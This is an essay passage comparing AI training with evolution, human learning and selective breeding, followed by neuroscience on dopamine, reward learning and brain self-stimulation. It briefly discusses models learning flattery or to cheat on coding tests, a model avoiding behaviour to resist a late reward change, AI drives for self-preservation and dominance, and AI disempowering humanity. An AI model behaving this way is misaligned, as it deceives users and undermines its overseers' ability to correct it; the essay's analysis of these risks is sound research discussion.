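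They also think that gradient descent would find different solutions from natural selection even in the same environment. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* explains that selection had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes. That left no room for a complete guide to when lying helps, and making people really care about honesty was a simpler way to make them look honest. The largest version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than a thousand times the size of the genome, so a guide to lying might well fit.

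But the human brain has plenty of room for such a guide too. Adults learn a great deal about when they could lie safely, and many are still honest. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that innate drives formed under the genome's limits keep people honest. The argument then depends on how strong those drives are, which was also the main issue between Byrnes and Pope.

Yudkowsky disagreed with the blogger Scott Alexander on a related point in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the transcript of an online chat. Yudkowsky doubted that gradient descent would find the equivalent of 7.5 megabytes of genetic brain-wiring information plus a childhood. A reader objected that gradient descent wouldn't have to find the 7.5 megabytes, because engineers could write them, just as they already write a network's layout and its reward rules. Engineers could do this in principle, but nobody yet knows what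 to write.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to show that training can produce drives that don't match the training criterion. They don't claim that AI training closely resembles evolution, and they argue separately that the differences between the two make kindness less likely. In the discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Byrnes accepts evolution as a perfectly good example of such a mismatch, though he says other examples would do as well.

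### A conversation as a lifetime

Jacob Buckman, an AI researcher, thinks people have matched the wrong parts of AI training and biology. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, he lists ways in which training is unlike human learning. A model needs several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. Teaching it a new skill by adjusting its weights, the learned numbers inside it, takes a large dataset, while a person may need only a few examples. This training can also ruin an old skill. Models finish training before they are used, a division that human learning doesn't have.

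These differences are less puzzling if training corresponds to evolution and a lifetime corresponds to what Buckman calls in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from the text it is given while its weights stay fixed. For example, a chatbot can usually write a poem using three words that someone has just invented and explained to it. But it won't be able to use those words correctly in the next conversation unless it has a saved record of them.

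Buckman also points to a mathematical connection. Under some simplifying assumptions, biologists describe how selection changes the average value z of a trait by

Δz = G × d(ln W)/dz,

where W is average fitness and G is the heritable variation in the trait. Gradient descent changes a parameter θ by

Δθ = −α × dL/dθ,

where L is the model's error and α is the learning rate. Both rules take a small step in whichever direction helps locally. But selection needs variation to work on, as in the breeders' formula, whereas gradient descent needs no population of slightly different models. The formulas therefore support the comparison while also showing one of its limits.

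*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* uses the same mapping. It suggests that ChatGPT knows about Lincoln in the way a child knows to pull her hand away from a hot oven, and that only what a user tells it resembles what a person learns in life. The author later withdrew most of this, partly because a reader objected that the quantities don't match. Perhaps 99.9% of the information in a person's brain connections comes from experience, and the genome is tiny by comparison. A language model, however, gets far more information from training than from conversation. A million words of conversation take up about 6 megabytes as text, less than a hundred-thousandth of the space Llama's parameters need.

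The author replied that a short program can do a lot, so the genome may matter more than its size suggests. That's fair, but the mapping has another problem that matters more for values. A person's reward signals keep changing her brain throughout her life, whereas a model's weights stay fixed during an ordinary conversation, so any change in what it pursues comes from the way it already responds to text.

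One defender of the mapping accepts that the order is reversed. People do most of their predictive learning within a lifetime, whereas a language model does it during the phase that is supposed to match evolution. He thinks this probably makes alignment harder, because facts about the world get mixed up with whatever serves as the reward circuitry.

Buckman's comparison may fit better as models do more of their learning in context. Charlie Steiner, replying in the same discussion as Byrnes, expects future systems to do a lot of meta-learning, in which training produces a system that is good at learning. The network that learned to switch levers with its weights frozen is a small example. A larger one would be an agent that works on a project for weeks and keeps notes, and whose aims could change without anyone retraining it.

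### Two gaps

The choice between evolution and lifetime learning as a model for AI training may matter less than it seems, because people don't maximize genetic fitness, and most don't maximize reward either. In one forum debate, a participant who used much the same mapping as Byrnes predicted that an AI's values will differ both from what would score highest in training and from what its makers wanted.

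Another participant imagined a designer called Ev who set out, a hundred thousand years ago, to build humans who would spread their genes. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm and thought hard about what to reward. If she chose food, sex and the respect of others, her humans would do well on the savannah, but their descendants would invent contraception and diet drinks. Ev would get a result she didn't want even though she, unlike evolution, had foresight.

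The two gaps don't simply add up. Let V be what the system pursues, R what would earn the most reward, and G what its designer wanted. If d is some rough measure of distance between goals, then

|d(V, R) − d(R, G)| ≤ d(V, G) ≤ d(V, R) + d(R, G).

For instance, if the reward is 3 units from the designer's goal and the system's values are 2 units from the reward, those values could be 1 to 5 units from the goal. A father who refuses a pleasure electrode and looks after his children moves away from maximum reward but closer to genetic fitness. The health coach from earlier stays close to its reward function but far from what its makers wanted. Nobody has a measure of d, so this notation only helps keep the two gaps separate.

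Optimists expect the gap between an AI's values and its makers' wishes to be smaller than the gap between human values and what evolution selected for, since developers can give much more feedback than evolution did. The first participant wasn't sure how large this advantage is. He estimated that evolution takes around fifty years to give feedback, long enough to count grandchildren, while a big training run takes around five months, only 120 times shorter. The optimist answered that selection usually needs thousands of years to build a noticeable trait. A model also gets feedback many times within those five months, so comparing a run's length with a few generations understates the advantage. The more serious problem is that this feedback can often be wrong.

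### Dogs, hens and tigers

Unlike Ev, a breeder can watch how each generation turns out and change course. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano therefore prefers to compare AI training to breeding rather than natural selection. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction) would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human abilities. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, he thinks it might break down only far beyond that range. He calls this conclusion tentative and agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI could well disempower humanity.

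Dogs are the obvious example of selective breeding. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that they have smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. But an animal can be good with people without wanting what they want. The essay imagines superintelligent dogs that might replace humanity with ideal owners, who would love them and play with them more than people ever could.

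Breeding also goes wrong in ways that should worry an AI developer. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* says that breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop produces bullies that stop their neighbours from laying. In Pope's beetle example, selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae, rather than the restraint people tend to expect. The optimist answers that breeders should think harder about what they are selecting for. A farmer who compared whole coops instead of single hens wouldn't favour bullies in the same way. This approach works well when someone has already noticed the problem.

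One reader complained that the book's *Resources for Chapter 4* has no answer to Christiano, and a MIRI staff member offered a personal one. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection acted on what deer could see, so the colour could become absurd. AI developers likewise can select only for what they check. Even dog breeders, who start with an animal whose other traits are mostly familiar, have produced pugs that struggle to breathe, and AI developers start from random numbers instead.

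The optimist replied that neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their data, not arbitrary ones, and that developers can supply billions of examples. Breeding is more limited, since nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. The staff member agreed that networks have this tendency but doubted that it is strong enough. The optimist's argument is strongest for traits that the examples cover and weaker for behaviour that no example could safely test, such as what a system does once nobody can stop it.

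Unlike the lifetime comparison, breeding involves someone who chooses what to encourage, as AI developers do. A person can't choose her reward circuits, and they may reward her for humiliating someone or getting away with a lie. Parents also choose what to praise and punish, but praise and punishment work only because the child's own circuits respond to them.

Market competition could take some of this choice away from developers. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. Hendrycks's argument concerns which AI systems spread and isn't an analogy for training, so it could apply even if each system learned much as a child does.

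### A language model's training, stage by stage

Pretraining is a bit like the early years when a child hears speech and learns to predict what comes next. But the child also grabs things, gets hungry and feels pain, and she loves milk and her mother long before she can follow a story about betrayal. A language model, by contrast, learns about betrayal, honesty and reward before any reward shapes its behaviour. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that learning human concepts this early makes those concepts more likely to structure an AI's motives.

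Yudkowsky and Soares compare the same stage to sitting in a box for trillions of hours and predicting the conversations of aliens. A good predictor can work out what a drunk alien will say without getting drunk, and it can likewise predict friendly remarks without becoming friendly. This is true, but later training could still build on the friendly patterns. Because the model learns such patterns early, reward can strengthen good ones, but also ones like flattery.

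Next, people write or choose examples of good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like them. This resembles teaching a child to say "thank you" or an apprentice carpenter to copy a joint. But a child imitates some people and ignores others, often because she likes or admires the ones she imitates, while training changes the model regardless of whose answer it is. In both cases, the lesson may change only outward behavior.

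Developers then train the model on judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions become the reward. Sometimes an AI judges the answers instead, using written principles. The human counterpart is approval from parents and teachers, but approval matters to a child because she has feelings that respond to it, while the model's reward is the judge's score itself. Soares points out that the ratings can also be ambiguous. If none of the raters is prone to psychosis, their approval may look the same whether it favours helping people or flattering them.

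Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which has no clear counterpart in childhood. If the new model ends up with the best balance between reward and penalty, the probability it gives to an answer y is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the answer's earlier probability, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model chooses between an honest answer and a flattering lie, the lie had a one-in-a-million chance, and it now earns 5 points more. With β at 1, its chance rises only to about 1 in 6,700. With β at 0.2, the model tells the lie nearly every time. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* finds this kind of penalty reassuring, but how reassuring it is depends a lot on β.

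At the fourth stage, the reward comes from automatic checks on work such as maths answers and code. This is like a child practising free throws until the ball goes in. But the child also gets tired, wants lunch and cares whether her friend is watching, so many other rewards compete with the score. The model may attempt one problem dozens of times, and only the checker influences the update. The optimist's case assumed that pretraining shaped most of the model's behaviour and that reward adjusted it only slightly, so the case weakens as developers put more effort into this stage.

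A model's use after training resembles adult life, except that the weights usually stay fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the language models of 2024 to people with amnesia who remember events from before their injury but not yesterday's conversation. Newer products can save notes for the model to read later, but reading notes is not quite the same as having learned from the experience.

Copying a model has no human counterpart. Thousands of conversations can run on the same weights at once, so a bad tendency can appear in all of them on the same day, but developers can also fix it in all of them. They can restore an earlier version of the model, which parents can't do with a child, and retrain it on different data. They can also look at every number inside it, though they often can't tell what the numbers mean. When developers train a new model from scratch, an older one can help write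 its training data or grade its answers, which is a little like one generation teaching the next.

### Where the predictions differ

Almost everyone in this debate expects some difference between what training rewards and what a system pursues, so finding one wouldn't show which comparison is best. They disagree more about what the difference will look like and what would reduce it.

| Comparison | What to expect from a more capable system | What would help |
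|---|---|---|
| Evolution, for Yudkowsky and Soares | Strange drives that become obvious when it has new options | Much more time to understand how drives form, before anyone builds it |
| One lifetime, for Pope | Values close to what it found rewarding earlier | Good rewards and experiences in training |
| One lifetime, for Byrnes | Callousness, if it learns mainly from reward and lacks social drives | A reward function that does the work of human social instincts |
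| A conversation as a lifetime | Habits fixed in training, but aims that may develop in context | Tests that last as long as real use |
| Breeding, for Christiano | Chosen traits that may last well past present abilities | Continual selection by careful overseers |

One way to test these views is to run a hundred copies of a model in month-long conversations, with different tasks and companions but the same fixed weights. If a conversation is like a lifetime, the copies could come to want quite different things, as identical twins raised in different countries might. If training is like a lifetime, the copies are more like one adult living through a hundred different months, and most of what they care about should stay the same.

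A second test would change the reward late in training. The breeding comparison suggests that a model's character should change to fit the new reward, though perhaps slowly. On Pope's view, values that formed early should persist to some degree, particularly if the model can foresee the change and avoid the behaviour that would cause it. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* mentions that narrow training can cause large changes in a model's whole personality, which recent rewards rarely do to a person. This is some evidence against the lifetime comparison, unless the changes are shallow and easy to reverse.

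## Whether the brain learns values from reward

Recent rewards may change a person's character less than a language model's because the brain learns from reward differently. The lifetime comparison assumes that a reward signal trains the brain roughly as it trains a machine. The best-known evidence for this assumption comes from recordings of dopamine neurons, and several groups of neuroscientists and psychologists now dispute what those recordings mean.

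### Juice, a light and a missing drop

Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine into many brain regions, including the striatum and the front of the cortex. Researchers have long linked these neurons with reward. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways containing these neurons, often in preference to food or sex, and drugs that block dopamine make animals slower to learn to press a lever for food.

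Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, offered an explanation of what dopamine neurons do. In one experiment they discuss, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to get a drop of juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due, over a second after the light. Nothing in the monkey's surroundings changed at that moment, so its brain must have stored a prediction of when the juice would arrive.

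This pattern matches a quantity from temporal difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s and that engineers use to train machines. At each step the learner computes an error,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward it has just received, V(now) is the future reward it expected from the situation it is leaving, V(next) is what it expects from the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. It then adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

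Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so waiting for it has a value of about 0.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, with juice | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After training, with juice | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After training, without juice | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

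If the learner adds half of each error, the light's value goes from 0 to 0.5 after the first trial, then to 0.75, and eventually gets very close to 1. By then the light produces an error of its own, which can give value to whatever reliably comes before the light, such as the experimenter's footsteps. Value can spread this way from juice to things several steps removed from it.

The firing of dopamine neurons matches the prediction error, δ, impressively well. On this account, dopamine signals δ rather than the reward, r, which has to come from somewhere else, such as the innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

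The model also assumes that the brain keeps track of time after the light. In the model, a chain of separate signals does this, one for each moment. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this, and one of the main challenges to their account starts from that gap in knowledge.

### Looking back from the reward

Animals may learn by looking backwards instead. According to Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, an animal that gets something important searches its memory for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain. Suppose a light comes on 100 times and juice always follows, but another 300 drops of juice arrive without a light. Looking forwards, the light predicts juice perfectly. Looking backwards from the juice, a light came first only a quarter of the time. Bayes's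 rule connects the two,

P(juice | light) = P(light | juice) × P(juice) / P(light),

so an animal that stores the backward figure can still work out the forward one. In this theory, dopamine marks an event as something whose cause is worth learning.

Jeong's team measured dopamine in mice in the nucleus accumbens core, a part of the striatum where they thought the evidence for prediction errors was strongest. They ran eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. In the first, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The early drops should be the most surprising, so the prediction-error theory predicts that the dopamine response will shrink a little as the mice get used to the place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice licked up the sugar water eagerly from the first drop, so the increase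 wasn't just due to their being slow to find out that they liked it.

In another test, mice learned that sugar came three seconds after a sound, and then the researchers stopped giving the sugar. The mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but the sound kept triggering dopamine well after that. When the researchers instead kept giving sugar after each sound and added free sugar between sounds, as with the extra juice above, the dopamine response to the sound faded faster than when they gave no sugar.

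In the most direct test, mice received two cues in a row, followed by sugar. The researchers kept the dopamine neurons suppressed from the second cue until the sugar arrived. Under the error theory, this should have prevented the mice from learning, but every mouse learned.

These results are hard to reconcile with the usual version of the error theory, but they don't refute every version. The theory's predictions depend on how the animal is assumed to divide its experience into situations. Jeong and colleagues concede that some other division might fit their data, but they object that allowing any division makes the theory impossible to refute at present. In the same year, Amo and colleagues reported that dopamine activity moves gradually backwards from the reward to the cue during learning, as the error theory predicts. Jeong's mice didn't show this. In support of the newer theory, Garr,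 Cheng and colleagues, in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, paired two cues with different foods and also gave rats one of the foods without a cue. The rats' response to that food's cue weakened. But two members of the team had also worked on Jeong's study, so this isn't fully independent support.

The choice between these theories makes only a limited difference to the comparison with AI, because in both, a few innately important events drive learning about whatever came before them. That is most of what Pope and Byrnes need for their arguments. The theories differ about credit assignment. A learner that looks backwards from a reward to its cause need not forget that cause when the rewards stop. This may partly explain why people stay attached to things that no longer reward them.

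### Dopamine without reward

Dopamine also responds when there is no reward to predict. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) taught rats that one neutral cue followed another, and later taught them to connect a cue with a reward. Dopamine release tracked the rats' prediction errors in both kinds of learning. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue after the reward. Animals normally learn something about such a cue, but they didn't when the researchers silenced dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue. The team suggests that dopamine is a general teaching signal rather than a signal of value.

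If dopamine supports learning by both prediction and reinforcement, the two are less separate in a brain than in Pope and Turner's account or in the training of a language model. A burst of dopamine also doesn't show by itself that a reward has occurred.

One dopamine signal seems to have nothing to do with value. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to choose between actions according to a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine tracked how unexpected the mouse's own movement was. A simple way to write such a rule is

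ΔH(a) = α(1[a] − H(a)),

where H(a) is the strength of the habit of responding to this sound with action a, and 1[a] is 1 if the mouse has just done so and 0 if it did something else. Reward doesn't appear in the rule. If the mouse goes left nine times out of ten, its habit of going left settles around 0.9, whether or not going left pays. If it goes left and right equally often, neither habit gets ahead.

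Such a rule can't find the right answer, so in the team's models and experiments the reward prediction error circuits had to favour the right action first. The second signal then made the choice stable. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the study, says in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* that this is probably how habits form, and that relying on habits may free the brain to think about other decisions.

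The bracketed term in this rule is nearly the same as one in the REINFORCE update, which multiplies it by the reward. Pretraining adjusts a language model's scores for the next word in a similar way, raising the score of whichever word came next, regardless of whether it was a good choice. The brain's habit learning therefore looks more like pretraining than like training by reward, except that the mouse learns to repeat its own actions, while the model learns to repeat human writing.

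### Memory and habit in people

Psychologists have long used reinforcement learning to explain how people behave in simple trial-and-error experiments. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants and concluded that two other processes fit the data better. Working memory holds a few recent results for a short time, while a slow habit process strengthens whatever response a person makes to a picture or sound, even if it earns nothing. Neither process calculates how valuable an action is, but together they can produce behaviour that looks like value learning, because a person who remembers that a key worked will press it again, and the repetition becomes a habit.

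The two explanations predict different behavior when people have to learn many responses at once, which overloads working memory. Someone using ordinary reinforcement learning would still gradually drop the responses that earned nothing. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), a summary of a presentation by Collins, reports that people under this load didn't avoid mistakes that had already earned nothing.

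A much larger experiment also found a problem with the standard models. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, had 862 people choose repeatedly among four keys, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points. The rewards drifted over time, so people had to keep learning. The best of many reinforcement learning models correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing. A neural network with a flexible memory predicted 68.3%.

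To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's learning formula with a small network that could learn any formula, but still let it keep only one running value for each key. This brought accuracy to just 60.8%. The model therefore needed a richer memory of what had happened, rather than a better formula.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* analyzes the same choices using short programs that an AI system found. For the chosen key, replacing the old value with the latest reward worked as well as the gradual update the programs first seemed to use, V ← V + α(r − V). Replacement is the case where α is 1. If a key has long given a reward of 80 and now gives 20, its value becomes 68 with an α of 0.2, but 20 with replacement. Replacement looks more like remembering the last result than slowly learning a value, though the values of the other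 keys did change gradually.

Some evidence points the other way. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) describes an experiment in which people made two choices in a row before finding out whether they had won. They planned whole sequences of actions, but they also did some ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a reward strengthens an earlier action without planning.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies to values. Experiments like these usually take minutes and reward people with points. A toddler who comes to love her grandmother learns from months of hugs and food, which is more than her working memory can hold. Habits of this kind also can't replace values. A habit links one response to one situation, whereas someone who wants to see her grandmother will take a bus, phone a taxi or walk. The experiments show that a person can look like a reinforcement learner without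 being one. They weaken the general case that people learn by reinforcement, but they provide little direct evidence about how a lasting attachment forms.

A critic of Turner's essay on reward had objected more broadly that human brains seem to contain a lot besides reinforcement learning. If the other parts strongly affect people's goals, we can learn little about an AI trained by reward from the fact that people don't pursue reward. Byrnes replied that the code for a reinforcement learning agent also contains other things, such as a part that learns to predict the world, and programmers still call it a reinforcement learning agent. He accepts that reward isn't the only thing that determines human goals, but thinks it has an outsized influence. His reply supports calling the brain a reinforcement learning agent but doesn't fully answer the objection, because one of the brain's other parts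 might be what keeps people from chasing reward, and an AI might not have it.

### What reward is in a person

Participants in experiments work for points as they would for juice, even though no innate circuit responds to a score of 81 on a screen. In the talk *Working memory transforms goals*, Collins suggests that working memory helps to set the reward function, so that an outcome people have never experienced, such as getting a video call to work, becomes rewarding because they have made it their goal. Her evidence is preliminary. If she is right, people partly make up their reward functions as they go along, unlike a Pac-Man agent, whose programmer sets its reward function.

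This makes it harder to say what a person's reward function is. De Font-Reaulx (2026) calls this the puzzle of reward in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk to philosophers. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the same number is used to update the learner and is what an ideal learner tries to maximize. It is difficult to find anything in people that plays both roles.

If reward is the innate signal that food, sex and injury produce, it is simple enough to train a brain but unlikely to be what people ultimately want. If it were, science and love would be only a means to getting more of the signal, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced it. Most people think that living like this would be a mistake.

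Reward could instead be success in whatever a person wants for its own sake, like proving a theorem or seeing her children thrive. These goals are worth pursuing, but she had to learn to want to prove theorems. If learning requires a reward, something else must have provided it.

De Font-Reaulx thinks the mind tries to estimate a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and treats reward signals as evidence about it. People likewise use the light that reaches their eyes to judge how far away a tree is, without trying to see as much light as possible. The pleasant taste of a doughnut is evidence that the doughnut is good, but reading that it has 600 calories is also evidence, and may make a person want it less. The signal from an electrode in the reward circuits would be like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it works.

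Ordinary temporal difference learning still works on this view if the signal is right on average. If a snack has a basic value of 2 and its signals vary around an average of 2, the estimate will settle near 2. But if the snack is so sweet that its signals average 6, the estimate will settle near 6, and only some other source of evidence could correct it, not more eating.

De Font-Reaulx's view neatly explains why someone could learn from reward without wanting it. Turner also thinks this is possible, but he and Pope describe many separate influences competing over a decision, whereas de Font-Reaulx puts a single quantity, basic value, behind them all. He says basic value is whatever plays this role in the mind and need not exist in the world, much as we could explain the behaviour of a man who lives for holiness without believing in holiness ourselves. That avoids a hard philosophical question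 but makes the view difficult to test. If a man presses the button all day, he might be treating misleading evidence as good evidence, or he might simply want the signal. To tell these apart, someone would have to find a difference in his brain or behaviour. An AI developer would also have to make the system treat its reward as evidence.

### Can people be misaligned with a signal they don't maximize?

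One early critic of Pope's optimism thought it made no sense to call people misaligned with their reward circuits. If people don't maximize any signal, or even tend towards maximizing it as they learn, he saw no reason to call some simple part of the brain "the reward". He would conclude that the comparison with a reinforcement learning agent had failed, not that people were misaligned. He wanted evidence that people would end up maximizing the signal under normal conditions, and that they go wrong when conditions change. He didn't think people would normally end up maximizing it, because nobody tries enough different lives to discover which one brings the most reward.

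Turner replied, as he does in his essay on reward, that machines trained by reward generally don't maximize it either. His example was a circuit that responds to sugar. A child who first gets sugar from lollipops learns to like lollipops, and one who gets it from chocolate learns to like chocolate. If only an electric current applied to her taste buds activated the circuit, she would learn to like the current. The circuit is the same in each case, so what it rewards can't be identical to what any one child comes to like.

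The critic defined the circuit's objective differently, as whatever behaviour the circuit tends to produce, so a child who loves lollipops is doing exactly what the circuit "aims" at. But on that definition no learner could be misaligned with its training, not even an AI that everyone would agree had learned the wrong thing.

Turner argued that the criterion needn't be a single number, because otherwise developers could abolish inner misalignment just by splitting an AI's reward into several parts, which is absurd. He is right that any criterion will do for the general argument, but having several parts makes it harder to tell when someone has missed out on reward. Suppose one evening would score 3 for company and 1 for food, and another would score 1 and 3. Neither scores higher overall unless there is some way to weigh company against food. An electrode that drove every reward circuit harder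 than ordinary life does would score higher on any weighting, so a person who turns it down clearly isn't maximizing reward, but most everyday choices don't offer such a clear test.

### Values that come from language

Reward plays a smaller part in a rival account. A researcher who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning agrees with much of shard theory, but thinks people get most of their abstract values, like justice or loyalty to a country, from language and culture. Societies developed these ideas over a very long time, partly because large groups need rules to hold together. A child learns them mainly by predicting what people will say, much as a language model does. Innate rewards tie the ideas to things she cares about, and imitation helps turn them into behaviour.

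He points out that once people have enough food and a safe home, innate rewards give them little guidance, but they still have to decide how to vote and what to do for a living. People also change their values, sometimes dramatically, after having a conversation or reading a book, without any new experience of what they now value differently.

A made-up example shows how a small amount of reward could shape values beyond the act it followed. A girl is scolded for taking her brother's toys, so the idea of stealing gets a value of −5. Years later, a teacher tells her that plagiarism is a kind of stealing. If her brain stores the two ideas with a similarity of 0.8 and passes on value in proportion, plagiarism starts at −4, even though she has never seen anyone do it.

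The researcher calls his account speculative and says it is almost certainly wrong in many respects. It explains differences between cultures well, since two babies with similar reward circuits can grow up to disagree about whether eating bacon is a sin. It is less good at explaining the sociopaths Byrnes described, who had learned the same moral language as everyone else but weren't moved by it. Similarly, a historian can predict what a Viking would have found honourable without wanting to do it. People seem able to learn a value through language without being motivated by it, so the account still depends heavily on the rewards that are supposed to link learning a value to caring about it. That makes it closer to Byrnes's account than it first appears. Culture may supply most of the content of people's values, while innate drives determine whether people care about them.

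If the account is right, models trained mostly on text start with far more of what people have than a comparison with a baby suggests. They have already learned ideas that took human societies thousands of years to develop. The researcher would have a model use its knowledge of human morality to judge possible plans, then train it on those judgments. He thinks people's writing about morality reflects their ideals better than their behaviour does. In his view, the hard part is finding out whether and how basic rewards make a person truly want what her culture praises.

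A language model has no hunger or scoldings to connect its ideas to anything, so later training would have to make those connections. By the arithmetic of the plagiarism example, rewarding honest answers on a few topics could make a model more honest on many others. The effects of rewarding it for cheating on a few coding tests could spread just as widely, which would fit the finding that narrow training sometimes changes a model's whole personality. An adult has decades of experience attached to her ideas, so a month at a dishonest company probably won't change many of them. A model has no such experience when its reward training begins, so its first rewards may count for much more.

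## Whether people wirehead or exploit their reward systems

Decades of experience may stop a bad month at work from changing what an adult cares about, but they might not protect her from a device that produces reward whenever she likes. Pope thinks they mostly would, since most people would refuse the button he imagined, which brings endless reward but kills a relative.

### A button with a terrible price

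Pope is surely right about what most people would do, but the dead relative does most of the work in this example. Suppose a woman gives each unit of reward a weight of w and her brother's life a value of L. She refuses a button that would bring her R units of reward if

wR < L.

Her refusal shows that she cares about something besides reward, since L would otherwise be zero, but w could be zero or just smaller than L/R. She might happily press the button every morning if she lost nothing else she values by doing so. Similarly, a man who won't sell a kidney for a million dollars may still care a lot about money.

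Pope's case is therefore evidence against Byrnes's strong drive to wirehead, but not against the weak one, where people want more reward if nothing else is at stake. Testing for the weak drive would require a reward button that is free, safe and private, and nobody has run that experiment. The closest real cases all have some drawback, such as brain surgery, arrest or a hangover.

### Rats with a lever

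Rats have come closest to having a button that produces reward on demand. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that triggered a short burst of current. After three hours, they switched off the current for half an hour. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the researchers scored each rat by the share of 30-second periods in which it pressed the lever at least once. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, scored between 75% and 92% with the current on and between 6% and 21% with it off.

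Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported more extreme behaviour at other sites. Rats with a pedal that did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. Rats whose pedal stimulated the back of the hypothalamus often reached 5,000 presses an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified floor for more stimulation, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would tolerate for food.

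How the rats responded depended a lot on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed the lever about 1,000 times when it had access for only an hour a day, and about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. This looked to Olds like real satiation. He found no similar satiation with hypothalamic electrodes.

The well-known story of rats that press a lever for brain stimulation until they starve depends on how long they have access to food and stimulation each day. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day to choose between a lever for food and a lever for stimulation, and some of those with hypothalamic electrodes chose stimulation and starved. But Valenstein and Beer had reported a year earlier that rats with food and stimulation available around the clock kept eating enough.

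A person with a family and a job might resist wireheading better than a laboratory rat, which has little else to do and hasn't spent decades forming attachments.

### People with a button or a dial

The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a few patients buttons that stimulated their own brains. The most famous, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old man. Heath was treating him for depression and, unethically, trying to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. That is about 500 presses an hour, a tenth of the rate that Olds often saw in rats with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus.

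A clearer case is a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations, which she could strengthen by turning a dial. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the case, and Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and stopped washing properly. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip that turned the dial, and carried on despite several episodes of a racing heart. Sometimes she begged others to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back.

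This woman let the stimulation harm other parts of her life, including her family life, so existing attachments don't always keep people from pursuing reward. But she got the electrode to treat her pain, and by the time she discovered its rewarding effect, it had already started to change what she wanted. Turner and Byrnes would expect this, because they argue that foresight protects people from rewards they haven't tried, but not from ones that have already affected them.

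One woman is also a very small sample. Well over a hundred thousand people have since received brain implants, mostly for movement disorders, and reports like hers are rare. That rarity is only weak evidence that people restrain themselves, because most implants target circuits that control movement and doctors usually limit what patients can adjust.

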